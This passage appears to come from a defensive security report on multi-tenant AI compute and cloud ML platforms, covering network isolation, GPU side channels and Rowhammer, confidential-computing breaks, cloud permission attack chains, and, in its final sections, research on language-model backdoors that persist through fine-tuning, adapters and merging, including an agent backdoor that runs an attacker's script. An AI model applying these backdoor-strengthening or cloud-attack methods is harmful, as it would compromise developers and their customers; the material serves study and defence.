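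InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys. Two machines can exchange data only if they belong to the same partition, so each customer should have its own. Other keys protect the network's controls. The management key stops an unauthorised machine from changing a network device's settings, and the subnet administration key protects the central directory of machines and routes. Without these keys, an attacker might be able to rewrite the settings that keep the partitions separate. Patel and colleagues list several more keys and report that Nvidia, which makes most InfiniBand equipment, published little about how to set them. They advise customers to require the keys in their contracts.

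Nanos and colleagues found mistakes in these keys on two clusters, using only standard diagnostic tools. On one cluster, the provider had created a new partition but left the default partition active and set the subnet administration key incorrectly. The testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints, some with names that identified other customers. They did not test whether they could also read or change anyone's traffic.

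On the other cluster, the provider had set no management key. The testers' four machines were correctly placed in their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but their own four could not reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider said it had not finished setting up the cluster because it was rushing to supply it for the test. Its marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword the finding, and SemiAnalysis refused. At least one of the two cases seems to date from November 2025, before the main round of testing.

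Many machines connect to these networks through BlueField cards, which Nvidia sells as "data processing units". Each card is a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers enforce their firewall and other network rules on the card, so that a customer with full control of the machine still cannot change them.

By default, however, the machine's administrator can install a new operating system on the card through a private link between the machine and the card. This makes sense in a company that owns its machines, but on a rented machine the administrator is often the customer. Nvidia offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the link. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found at least one machine where the link was open.

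A customer who put a malicious program on the card could interfere with the traffic of whoever rented the machine next. Providers usually prepare a machine for a new customer by erasing its disk and reinstalling the operating system, but the card keeps its software in its own storage, so the program would survive. Nanos and colleagues report no case of this, but they advise providers to reinstall the card's software between customers too.

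### Designs at CoreWeave and three large clouds

CoreWeave rents out whole machines without a hypervisor and avoids putting two customers on one machine. *CoreWeave*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes how the company uses the BlueField card in each machine as the boundary between customers and gives each customer a separate InfiniBand partition key. The company has also closed the links from the operating system to the management controller, a small chip that administrators use to control a machine remotely.

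When a machine passes to another tenant, CoreWeave restarts it from a clean copy of the operating system. It also checks the firmware's signatures, since a restart alone would not clean the card. Because of CoreWeave's restrictions, customers cannot use some standard tools for measuring performance. Nebius and Crusoe, two other neoclouds that rent out whole machines, run a virtual machine on each one. This makes network isolation simpler and lets them prepare machines for new customers faster.

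Amazon, Microsoft and Google mainly rent out virtual machines. Patel and colleagues count all three, along with Oracle and CoreWeave, among the few operators that enforce network isolation on separate cards. Amazon's version, Nitro, moves networking and storage to these cards and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. Amazon says its own staff cannot log in to it. A security chip also prevents the main processor from changing the machine's firmware, which protects the next tenant even when Amazon rents out a machine without a hypervisor.

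Microsoft's Azure Boost likewise moves network and storage work to separate hardware. Google uses a strengthened version of KVM, an open-source hypervisor, and its Titan chips check a machine's firmware at startup.

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and a well-designed platform can still run old software. Nanos and colleagues found that Azure's Kubernetes service had recent enough container tools but an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version. In the same comparison, an unnamed provider with a lower rating failed all four version checks that Azure passed.

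### Sharing one AI processor

A small job may not need a whole AI processor, so some platforms let several customers share one. The processor can switch rapidly between their programs, which is called time-slicing. Some Nvidia processors also have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits the processor so that each customer gets a fixed share of its computing units and memory.

MIG partitions still share some hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested Nvidia's GH200, which combines an AI processor with a main processor. All its MIG partitions share one limited set of hardware counters, which track how often the AI processor reads each block of the main processor's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the block into the AI processor's own memory to speed up later reads.

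A spy can read one of its own blocks 254 times, pause, and then read it twice more. If the block does not move, another program has probably displaced the block's counter during the pause. The time the shared driver takes to move a block also reveals when other tenants are active. The researchers used these delays to identify which of several language models a tenant in another partition was running, with roughly 90% accuracy. They could also estimate the length of the text it was processing to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

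This does not give the spy the text or the weights. But an accomplice program inside the victim's partition can send the spy about 8,500 bits a second through the counters. At that speed, sending a model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about four years, but a password would take a fraction of a second. Nvidia told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and because untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack does not require a shared link.

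Programs can also leave data behind in a processor's memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024) describes a flaw in AMD, Apple and Qualcomm processors that let one program read what another had just left in a small, fast memory area. On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), clearing the memory before another program uses it usually fixes such flaws, and manufacturers have patched many of them.

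Clearing the AI processor's memory does not remove copies from the server's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined consumer software for running language models. Even with a measure that cleared much of the leftover text, the researchers recovered prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants. They read the text from a snapshot of the host's memory. An ordinary tenant should not be able to take such a snapshot, but someone who had escaped from a container might, and could then read prompts from before the break-in.

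### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next row and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had used it against main processors' memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate Nvidia graphics card, the RTX A6000.

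They caused only eight flips in the parts of memory they tested, but one flip can ruin a model. In a common 16-bit format, five bits store the number's scale. Flipping the highest of these can multiply a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In their tests, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to less than 1%.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same effect to tamper with the card's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The card keeps these tables in memory that the attacker can disturb. The attacker arranged for a bit flip to make one of its own entries point to another page table, then edited that table to give itself access to all the card's memory. The researchers copied another program's secret keys and a language model's weights, and altered a shared software library so that models using it gave wrong answers. They then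 gained administrator rights on the host.

For that attack, the researchers assumed that the card's error correction was off. They found two cloud providers that offered such cards with it off by default, probably because error correction can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Nvidia recommends turning it on as a defence against Rowhammer. On these cards it can correct one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but if three are wrong it can "correct" the wrong bit.

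By September 2026 this defence had failed too. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intensive pattern of reads that caused about 150 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 as the strongest earlier attack. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected without detecting the mistake.

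A detected error stops every program on the card, and the researchers could cause about one an hour. The programs stop after about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table to take over a host that lacks a common memory protection. With the unnoticed error, the attack worked even on a host with that protection. Finding suitable bits first took about four days, but the final step took less than two minutes.

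The results cover only four models of workstation card. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in the processors that developers normally use to train large models. Nvidia also reports none on one kind of HBM, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. A customer like the insurer, who might fine-tune a small model on a cheap rented card, is therefore at greater risk than a frontier laboratory. Such a customer may also be unable to follow Nvidia's advice to turn on error correction. The researchers rented three of the four models, and the provider gave them no way to do so.

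### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to protect a customer's job even from someone who controls the host. The main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read. Nvidia's recent AI processors extend this protection to the computations they run. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for attestation, which is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software it is running. In principle, an attacker who used NVIDIAScape to take over the host could not read the insurer's letters or alter its model's weights. Confidential computing does not help if the malicious code is already inside the insurer's job.

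Nvidia's H100 leaves data unencrypted in the processor's own memory and on the direct links between processors, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links and adds protection for the memory.

Encryption takes time, mostly when data move between processors. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one server with the protection on and off. A well-configured question-answering service lost 1% to 3% of its speed, but standard software could lose 30% to 40% until they corrected its settings. Training on eight processors took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, because the processors constantly exchange results over encrypted links. With 8-bit numbers, it took 24% longer.

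These measurements cover only one server, while large training jobs use many. Without confidential computing, a network card can write directly into an AI processor's memory. The protected mode blocks this, so data must pass through the main processors over a path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Modern training networks often give each AI processor a connection of 50 gigabytes a second, so the slowdown could be severe. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown or test whether the protection was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology's success.

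Researchers had already broken this kind of protection in 2025, using a device they built for less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The device fits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. The researchers used this to build a dictionary of known values, match them against the traffic and work out the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation.

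They could use that key to sign false statements about what a machine was running. They also presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia processor in another computer as their own. A customer's checks would have passed even though the job ran without protection. Someone inside a data centre could do the same to the insurer, but a remote tenant could not install the device.

Intel (2025) responded that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Customers therefore have to know where their machines are and trust whoever guards them. Some services have begun to verify the location of their hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers guarded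 data centres more resistant to these attacks and does not expect robust hardware fixes soon.

Physical security cannot stop every attack on confidential computing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract, using only software, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

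## Keeping customers apart in accounts, permissions and storage

A container or virtual machine protects only what is on the server. Customers keep most of their data and models in separate storage services, which accept or refuse each request based on the requester's identity. If an attacker's job runs under an identity with enough permissions, the attacker can read other customers' files without escaping the container or virtual machine.

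### How a platform acts for its customers

When the insurer starts a job on Google's managed platform, the job runs in a tenant project, which Google owns and runs for the customer. A project is the unit in which Google Cloud groups machines, files and permissions. The insurer's letters stay in its own project, while Google keeps its ready-made container images in private registries that customers cannot open. The job may need both the letters and the images, so it runs under a service account that can access both. Google creates many of these accounts itself and calls them service agents.

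A program in the job gets its credentials from the metadata service, which any software on the machine can contact at an internal address. The service returns an access token, a string that proves the service account's identity for a limited time, typically about an hour. The training program uses the token to get the letters from the storage service. A malicious library in the same container can request the same token and send it to an attacker, who can then read the insurer's storage from their own computer.

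The account's permissions determine what the attacker gets. According to Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, each service agent automatically receives a ready-made role in the customer's project. Google has to design these roles before it knows what any customer's job will do. The defaults probably tend to be generous because customers complain when a narrow role makes their jobs fail, but nobody notices an overly broad role until someone abuses it. In the English edition, *Vertex AI access control with IAM*, Google Cloud acknowledges that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than users need.

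Security researchers call the resulting weakness a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad permissions that uses them on behalf of someone who has few. Amazon makes this harder by requiring a separate permission to pass a role to a job. Google has a similar check when customers supply their own service account, but jobs get the default service agent automatically.

### Custom jobs and malicious models on Vertex AI

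Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and serving models. It became part of a larger product in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, but the research on its security uses the old name.

In 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at what a person could do with only the permission to start a custom training job. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how the researchers submitted a container image that gave them a command line inside the job, then got the job's token from the metadata service. The token belonged to the Custom Code Service Agent and let them create storage buckets (named containers for files), read, write to and delete any bucket in the customer's project, and read every table in its BigQuery databases. They also downloaded container images from Google's internal registries.

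The attacker in this case already has some access to the victim's project, perhaps as a contractor or through a stolen password. If the insurer let a contractor run training jobs on a set of public documents, the contractor could also have read the claims database. The researchers did not reach other customers' data this way.

The second attack they found required no account. An attacker publishes a malicious model, and someone at the insurer imports and deploys it. Google serves deployed models under a different service account, which has read-only access but could read the files of every other model deployed from the same project, including other teams' models. Those files included the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which Google's website did not let customers export. A thief with access to the same base model could add a stolen adapter to it and reproduce the insurer's model exactly.

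Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both problems but does not explain how. Google kept the broad default. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed that a user with even fewer permissions could obtain a token for the same Custom Code Service Agent. Vertex AI can run Ray clusters for its customers, and it attaches this agent to each cluster's main machine. Anyone with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could see a link on Google's website to a command line on that machine with administrator rights. Someone the insurer had allowed only to view its AI projects could therefore change its files and databases.

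Google told Shparaga and Hasson that this was "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team. Anyscale and Microsoft gave similar answers about Ray and Azure. Google's answer is harder to defend, because the role's name implies to managers that its holders can only view things.

Two limits apply to a Google token. The service account's role lists the actions the account may take, and the token's scopes list the services that will accept the token. In Shparaga and Hasson's test, the role allowed the agent to create tokens for other service accounts, but the scopes, which Google had set more carefully, blocked this.

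Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) reports the opposite case in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. The service agent's scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but its role gave no access to them. The role did let the researchers read all the storage in the customer's project and download private images from Google's registries. An intruder could therefore study software that every customer used, but Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images. Google also rewrote its documentation and advised customers to replace the default service agent with an account of their own.

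### Replacing a model during upload

All of these attacks require someone inside the customer's project or a model the customer chose to import. But in March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw that let an outsider tamper with a customer's own model. The flaw was in the software development kit (SDK), the Python library customers install to work with Vertex AI.

When a customer uploads a model, the SDK first copies it to a storage bucket, and Google's service agent then reads it from there. Customers can specify a bucket. If they didn't, the affected versions of the SDK built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and anyone can claim an unused one. The affected versions checked whether a bucket with the expected name existed, but not who owned it.

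An attacker could therefore work out the name, create the bucket in their own project and open it to other users. The insurer's engineers would then upload their model to the attacker's storage without any warning. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* gives the timing from one test:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The victim's model arrives in the attacker's bucket |
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's program detects it |
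| 1.4 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service agent reads the replacement |

The attacker had about a second to spare when replacing the victim's model. The replacement was a pickle file, so its code ran when the victim deployed the model. The code sent the researchers a token for the account that serves models. With the token, they could read other models deployed from the victim's project, the names of the project's databases and tables, and logs from Google's tenant project. Unit 42 had used the same kind of account to copy other models in 2024, so Google's earlier fixes apparently did not stop this kind of account from reading other models.

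The attack worked only if the default bucket did not exist yet, the victim had not specified a bucket, and the attacker knew the project ID, which is often easy to find. The first condition held for any project that had never used the default bucket in that region. The most likely victims were therefore new customers and established ones moving into a new region.

Both files in the test were smaller than 3 kilobytes, so an attacker swapping in a full language model with a backdoor might have needed longer than 2.5 seconds. Stealing the victim's model did not require speed, because the SDK delivered a copy to the attacker's bucket.

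Google gave the report its highest severity rating and fixed the flaw in two steps. Version 1.144.0 of the SDK, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so that outsiders could not predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the customer. Unit 42 lists versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected and reports no real attacks.

Because the flaw was in software on customers' computers, each customer had to install the new version. Teams that pin their package versions would have kept the flawed SDK until someone chose a newer one. In 2024 the security company Aqua had found the same type of flaw, predictable bucket names, in several Amazon services, including SageMaker, and Amazon had fixed those cases.

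### Taking a notebook user's identity

An attacker can also bring the victim's identity into a machine the attacker controls. Vertex AI Workbench provides machines that run data scientists' notebooks. Some act as a particular person instead of a service account, so the notebook can open whatever that person can open. Google blocked remote logins and custom programs on these machines to protect the person's credentials.

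Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes a way around these blocks. The attacker created a notebook machine in their own project and named someone from another company as its user. If that person had authorised Workbench to act for them and opened the notebook from Google's website, Google placed their credentials on the attacker's machine. When the machine started, a built-in program reported its status to a web address and attached the current user's token to prove who was reporting. The attacker could set that address, and upgrading the machine after the victim had opened the notebook made the program run again and send the victim's token to the attacker.

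This was a form of phishing, because the attacker needed the victim to click. But the victim would see a genuine Google page and would not have to type a password, so the usual advice about suspicious websites would help much less. With the token, the attacker could reach the victim's data in any project the victim could access. Tenable calls this a full account takeover. Access tokens usually expire within about an hour, so the attacker would have had to work quickly or use the token to create longer-lasting access.

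Tenable reported the flaw on 23 November 2025, and Google confirmed a fix 12 weeks later. Google now stops customers from changing the reporting address and has removed the program from new notebook machines.

### The SAP AI Core chain

At Google, researchers mostly reached data belonging to the customer whose project they had entered. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers used an ordinary training job on SAP's AI Core to reach other customers' data. SAP is a German business software company, and AI Core is its service for training and running models. Customers often connect AI Core to their other systems, so it holds keys to their databases and cloud accounts.

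Wiz signed up as a customer in early 2024 and submitted a job, which SAP's platform ran in a container on a shared Kubernetes cluster. SAP let Wiz run its own code there but limited what the container could do. The container could not run as administrator, and a proxy running alongside it blocked nearly all its traffic to SAP's internal network.

The researchers then took five steps, none of which involved breaking out of the container through a flaw in the operating system:

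1. SAP's checks refused dangerous container settings but missed two. One let the researchers look inside the proxy, where they found a token for reading the network's configuration. The other let them run their program under the proxy's user number. The traffic rules exempted the proxy itself, so their program could now contact anything on the internal network.
2. A logging service gave its full configuration to anyone who asked. The configuration included Amazon keys, which opened a large store of logs from SAP's services and customers' containers.
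3. Six shared file systems required no password. They held customers' code and training data, sorted into folders by customer number, and anyone who could connect could change the files.
4. An old installation tool called Tiller also accepted requests without a password. It revealed keys to SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages. Some of these keys allowed changes, so an attacker could have tampered with the software that SAP ran for all its customers.
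5. Tiller also installed whatever the researchers sent. They sent a package that created a container with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

With those rights they could read and change other customers' jobs and read the keys that customers had stored in the service. Wiz demonstrated this with the keys from its own account, which opened its Amazon storage, its SAP database and its store of container images. An attacker could have used a real customer's keys to enter systems that had nothing to do with AI Core.

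The designers of each internal service apparently assumed that only trusted programs could connect to it, which would make a password seem unnecessary. One mistake in the proxy's settings then left all the services unprotected. A password on Tiller alone would have prevented the last two steps, although the researchers would still have reached the shared files.

Solo.io, which sells software based on the same proxy, Istio, argues in *Best practices for secure Istio deployment with Gloo Mesh Core* that Istio was not at fault. SAP had used a program inside the customer's own group of containers as a firewall and had not stopped customers from impersonating it. Solo.io has an interest in defending Istio, but Wiz's account supports its argument here. A firewall outside the customer's containers would not have depended on which user number the customer chose.

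Wiz reported the first problem on 25 January 2024, and three weeks later SAP fixed it and replaced the exposed keys. Twelve days after that, Wiz got around the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz says nobody compromised any customer data.

Google's design probably limited the harm in the Vertex AI cases. Google gives each customer separate tenant projects, so a token that could read every model in one project could still read only that customer's models. SAP, by contrast, kept many customers' files and keys on one cluster, under one set of administrators. Google's service agent could also download internal images but not change them, while SAP's keys allowed both.

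### Provider keys that open many customers' machines

Some platforms hold keys to their customers' machines so that they can set up the machines and connect customers to them. NVIDIA's Brev service gives developers ready-made machines with AI processors from several cloud companies. Developers connect to these machines with SSH, the standard method for controlling a remote computer. The machine stores a public key, and the user proves their identity with the matching private key, so anyone who has the private key can log in as that user.

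Many developers create a private key on their own computer and never share it, but Brev's command-line tool downloads the private key when the user logs in, according to NVIDIA. This saves the user some work, and the same key opens all of that user's machines. But because the service supplies the key, an intruder in the service may be able to copy it.

Intruders got into Brev in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* quotes a notice in which NVIDIA told customers of unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October. The information that may have been exposed included SSH keys that Brev had set up. NVIDIA replaced these keys on customers' machines and found no evidence of misuse. HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian report *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) says that NVIDIA did not publish the method or extent of the attack. *"Black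 October" for AI Developer Platforms*, by the security researchers Read and McCarthy (2026), noted on 2 November that NVIDIA had shared no technical details that would help others recognise the intruders.

NVIDIA's finding does not show that nobody used the keys. An intruder with a genuine key logs in the same way as its owner, so the records show an ordinary login from an unfamiliar address. Much of the evidence would be on customers' machines, and customers may have deleted some of those machines before the investigation began. New keys block future logins with the old ones, but an intruder would still have any checkpoint they had copied and any other way in they had installed. A Brev customer would therefore need to check the logins on each machine for those 16 days and replace any other passwords stored there.

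A provider can have access to a customer's cloud account as well as to individual machines. Qubole, which makes software for processing large amounts of data, asked customers to create a role in their Amazon accounts that Qubole's account could use. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker with credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole used these roles to enter several customers' accounts. The attacker read stored files, collected passwords and tested other credentials it found. Amazon accepted the requests because the customers had configured their accounts to trust Qubole's account.

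### Controls that would have stopped these attacks

The insurer could give each training job its own service account, with permission to read one folder of letters and write to one output folder. Unit 42's custom job could then have read nothing else. Google Cloud offers a setting that makes every workload on a shared resource, such as a group of machines reserved for training, use an account the customer manages. Separate accounts take staff time, because someone has to work out which permissions each job needs and update them when the job changes. They also do not protect the letters from a compromised job, because the job has to read them.

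Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen copy. The Amazon keys in SAP's logging service worked until someone replaced them, whereas a token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But malicious code inside a running job can request a new token whenever the old one expires. The Qubole attacker could likewise request new temporary credentials for each customer as long as the provider's credentials worked.

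Software that writes to storage should confirm who owns the bucket. Amazon's storage service lets a program state which account it expects to own a bucket, and refuses the request if the bucket belongs to anyone else. Google's second fix to the SDK added a similar check. Customers who create and name their own bucket first don't need to rely on the SDK's choice. They also need to restrict who can write to it, since Orca's test user in Azure replaced a script even though the right company owned the bucket.

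Blocking outbound network access makes stolen data and tokens harder to send out. In both of Unit 42's attacks on model serving, the malicious code contacted a server on the internet. A job without internet access may still reach the cloud's storage service, where an attacker can rent a bucket, so the block also has to cover storage outside the customer's account. The provider should enforce the block outside the container, so that the customer's code cannot change the rules the way Wiz did at SAP.

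Customers can encrypt their files with keys they control, usually in a key service run by the same cloud company. An intruder who copies the raw files then also needs permission to use the key to read them. If SAP had encrypted each customer's folder with a different key, and given each key only to that customer's jobs, the six open file systems would have revealed only encrypted data. These keys do not stop an intruder inside a job, because the key service decrypts files for any program with the job's identity. The customer can also cut off access by disabling one key, without having to find every copy of the data.

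Only the provider can separate the control plane, the software that manages the whole cluster, from customers' jobs. At SAP, these management tools were on the same network as containers running customers' code. Wiz argues that Kubernetes makes this mistake easy because it connects management software and customers' programs through shared interfaces, identities and machines. A safer design puts the management tools on separate machines and networks, and gives each customer a separate set where the cost allows. Customers can ask whether a platform works this way, but they usually can't check the answer.

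### What customers have to switch on

Customers have to turn on most of these controls themselves. The table's entry for the identity of Google's jobs comes from Google Cloud's current documentation. The other entries come from the three companies' 2025 documentation, and cloud companies often change their defaults.

| Protection | Amazon SageMaker | Google Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
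| Identity of a training job | The customer must choose a role | The Custom Code Service Agent, unless the customer names another account | A token for the workspace, unless the customer chooses a managed identity or the user's own |
| Internet access from the job | On, unless the customer selects network isolation or a closed private network | On, unless the customer sets up a service perimeter | On, unless the customer restricts the workspace's network |
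| Keys for stored data | Amazon's, unless the customer names their own | Google's, unless the customer names their own | Microsoft's, unless the customer names their own when creating the workspace |

Amazon's approach to identity is in principle the safest of the three, because no job can start until someone has chosen a role. But many teams use Amazon's ready-made policy for SageMaker, which lets a job read and write every bucket in the account with "sagemaker" in its name. The bucket that Amazon's Python library creates by default has such a name, so two teams in the same account that accept the defaults can overwrite each other's checkpoints.

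An Azure workspace usually saves a key to its own storage account, and jobs can use that key no matter who submitted them. Restricting a job's identity therefore does little unless the customer also sets the workspace to check the permissions of each user or job. Customers should also check each machine for the single sign-on setting that Orca exploited.

The job's identity is probably the most urgent thing for the insurer to change on any of the three platforms, because it determines what a thief can do with a stolen token. Closing the network takes more work, because many training programs download models or packages from the internet when they start, and the engineers would first have to copy these into the company's own storage.

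## How tampered models pass their faults to later models and products

Even if the insurer locks down its accounts and network, it can still bring tampering into its training job by downloading a base model that an attacker has altered. If it then sells its fine-tuned model to other insurers, the tampering may spread to them. Whether it does depends on where the attacker hid the tampering and what each later developer does with the model.

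| What the later developer does | Backdoor in the weights | Architectural backdoor | Malicious code in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the files | Passes on | Passes on | Passes on |
| Fine-tunes all the weights | Often weakens, sometimes survives | Passes on if the developer keeps the model definition | Runs at loading, but usually stays out of the new file |
| Trains an adapter | Usually passes on, because the base weights stay frozen | Passes on with the base model | Passes on to anyone who downloads the same base file |
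| Merges it with other models | Usually fades, unless the attacker prepared for merging | Passes on if the merged model uses the altered definition | Runs at loading, but usually stays out of the new file |
| Compresses it | Probably passes on, and some backdoors start working only now | Passes on if the tool converts the whole graph | Runs at loading, but usually stays out of the new file |
| Trains a new model on its outputs | Rarely passes on through text, more often through probabilities | Does not pass on | Does not pass on |

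The last two columns depend on what each tool writes to disk. A training program reads the numbers in the old file and writes them to a new one, so instructions hidden in an old pickle file normally aren't copied. But they have already run by then and could have altered the new file. Developers also tend to copy the Python files that define an unusual architecture, and these can contain malicious code and an architectural backdoor.

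Backdoors in the weights are harder to predict, and most of the research is about them.

### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor could last from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it malicious. A real attacker could post such text on websites from which developers collect training data, without needing access to a training job. The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

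Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The first used a trigger to make models write gibberish, in up to 100% of answers. The second used a trigger to make them repeat confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and biased their comparisons of products and facts. The fourth, meant to switch off safety training, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was malicious, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

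*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The researchers again poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then put the models through three kinds of clean training, ending with reinforcement learning. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, stating that the trigger called for the command. Imitation conversations demonstrating the behaviour worked less well in most tests.

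The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of prompts. When the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", it did so for 92.7% of prompts. Such paths could already exist on a victim's computer, so the attacker would not have to plant one. The attack is less reliable on a single try, since a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger thousands of times.

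The same attack succeeded for 13.1% of prompts on a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% on one with 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues take this as a warning about frontier models, which is plausible but extrapolates far beyond the three small models they tested.

Companies also build products on other firms' finished models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, according to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They tested what would happen if the supplied model had a backdoor, using one that made a coding agent send a file of passwords to an attacker whenever it read a program containing a certain comment. They then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

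Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. The researchers also made a strengthened version designed to last. The table shows how often each version still worked after the training.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
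| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

A short calculation explains how an attacker can strengthen a backdoor. Let L be the model's error on the backdoor, so that a low L means the backdoor works well. After one small step of clean training,

new L ≈ old L − learning rate × (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where the two g's are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task. If they point in opposite directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it. The attacker therefore trains the backdoor until L is very low, and adjusts the weights so that the two gradients conflict less. Zhan and colleagues did this without seeing the developer's data, using other examples of the same kind of task.

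Reinforcement learning probably did little because the trigger never appeared during that stage. The model never took the malicious action, so the reward could not discourage it.

These agents performed poorly at programming, so the results are limited evidence about real products. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that any developer who ran the test would notice.

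In other experiments too, ordinary backdoors faded during fine-tuning, while those designed to survive it lasted. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, which still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles almost exactly as well as one without a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a trigger chosen so that its gradients matched those of clean tasks, and reports over 99% persistence through several rounds of fine-tuning.

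### Adapters and merged models

A backdoor in a base model is more likely to survive LoRA than full fine-tuning, because LoRA leaves the base weights frozen. A developer who uses LoRA may publish only the adapter, in which case each user downloads the base model separately. If an attacker has tampered with that base model, all of these users download the backdoor with it.

Attackers can also publish a backdoored adapter for use on a clean base model. Users often combine adapters to get several skills. In *LoRATK* (2024), an infected programming adapter combined with a clean mathematics adapter still inserted the attacker's content 55% of the time.

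Merging does something similar with whole models. The usual methods start from the base model and add a share of the changes that each developer made to it:

merged weights = base + c1 × (changes in model 1) + c2 × (changes in model 2) + …

If a user averages three models, each c is one third, so only a third of the change that created the backdoor remains. This reduction can erase the backdoor. In *Merge Hijacking* by Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), a standard backdoor in the language model Llama-3-8B worked every time before the model was merged with two clean models and never afterwards.

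The researchers then designed a backdoor to survive merging. They isolated the weight changes that produced it, discarded many of the smaller ones and doubled the rest, so that enough would remain after merging diluted them. The backdoor worked in 92% to 100% of tests with four merging methods. The merged model lost about three percentage points of accuracy on one of its tasks and almost nothing on the others. The attacker did not need to know which models the victim would add.

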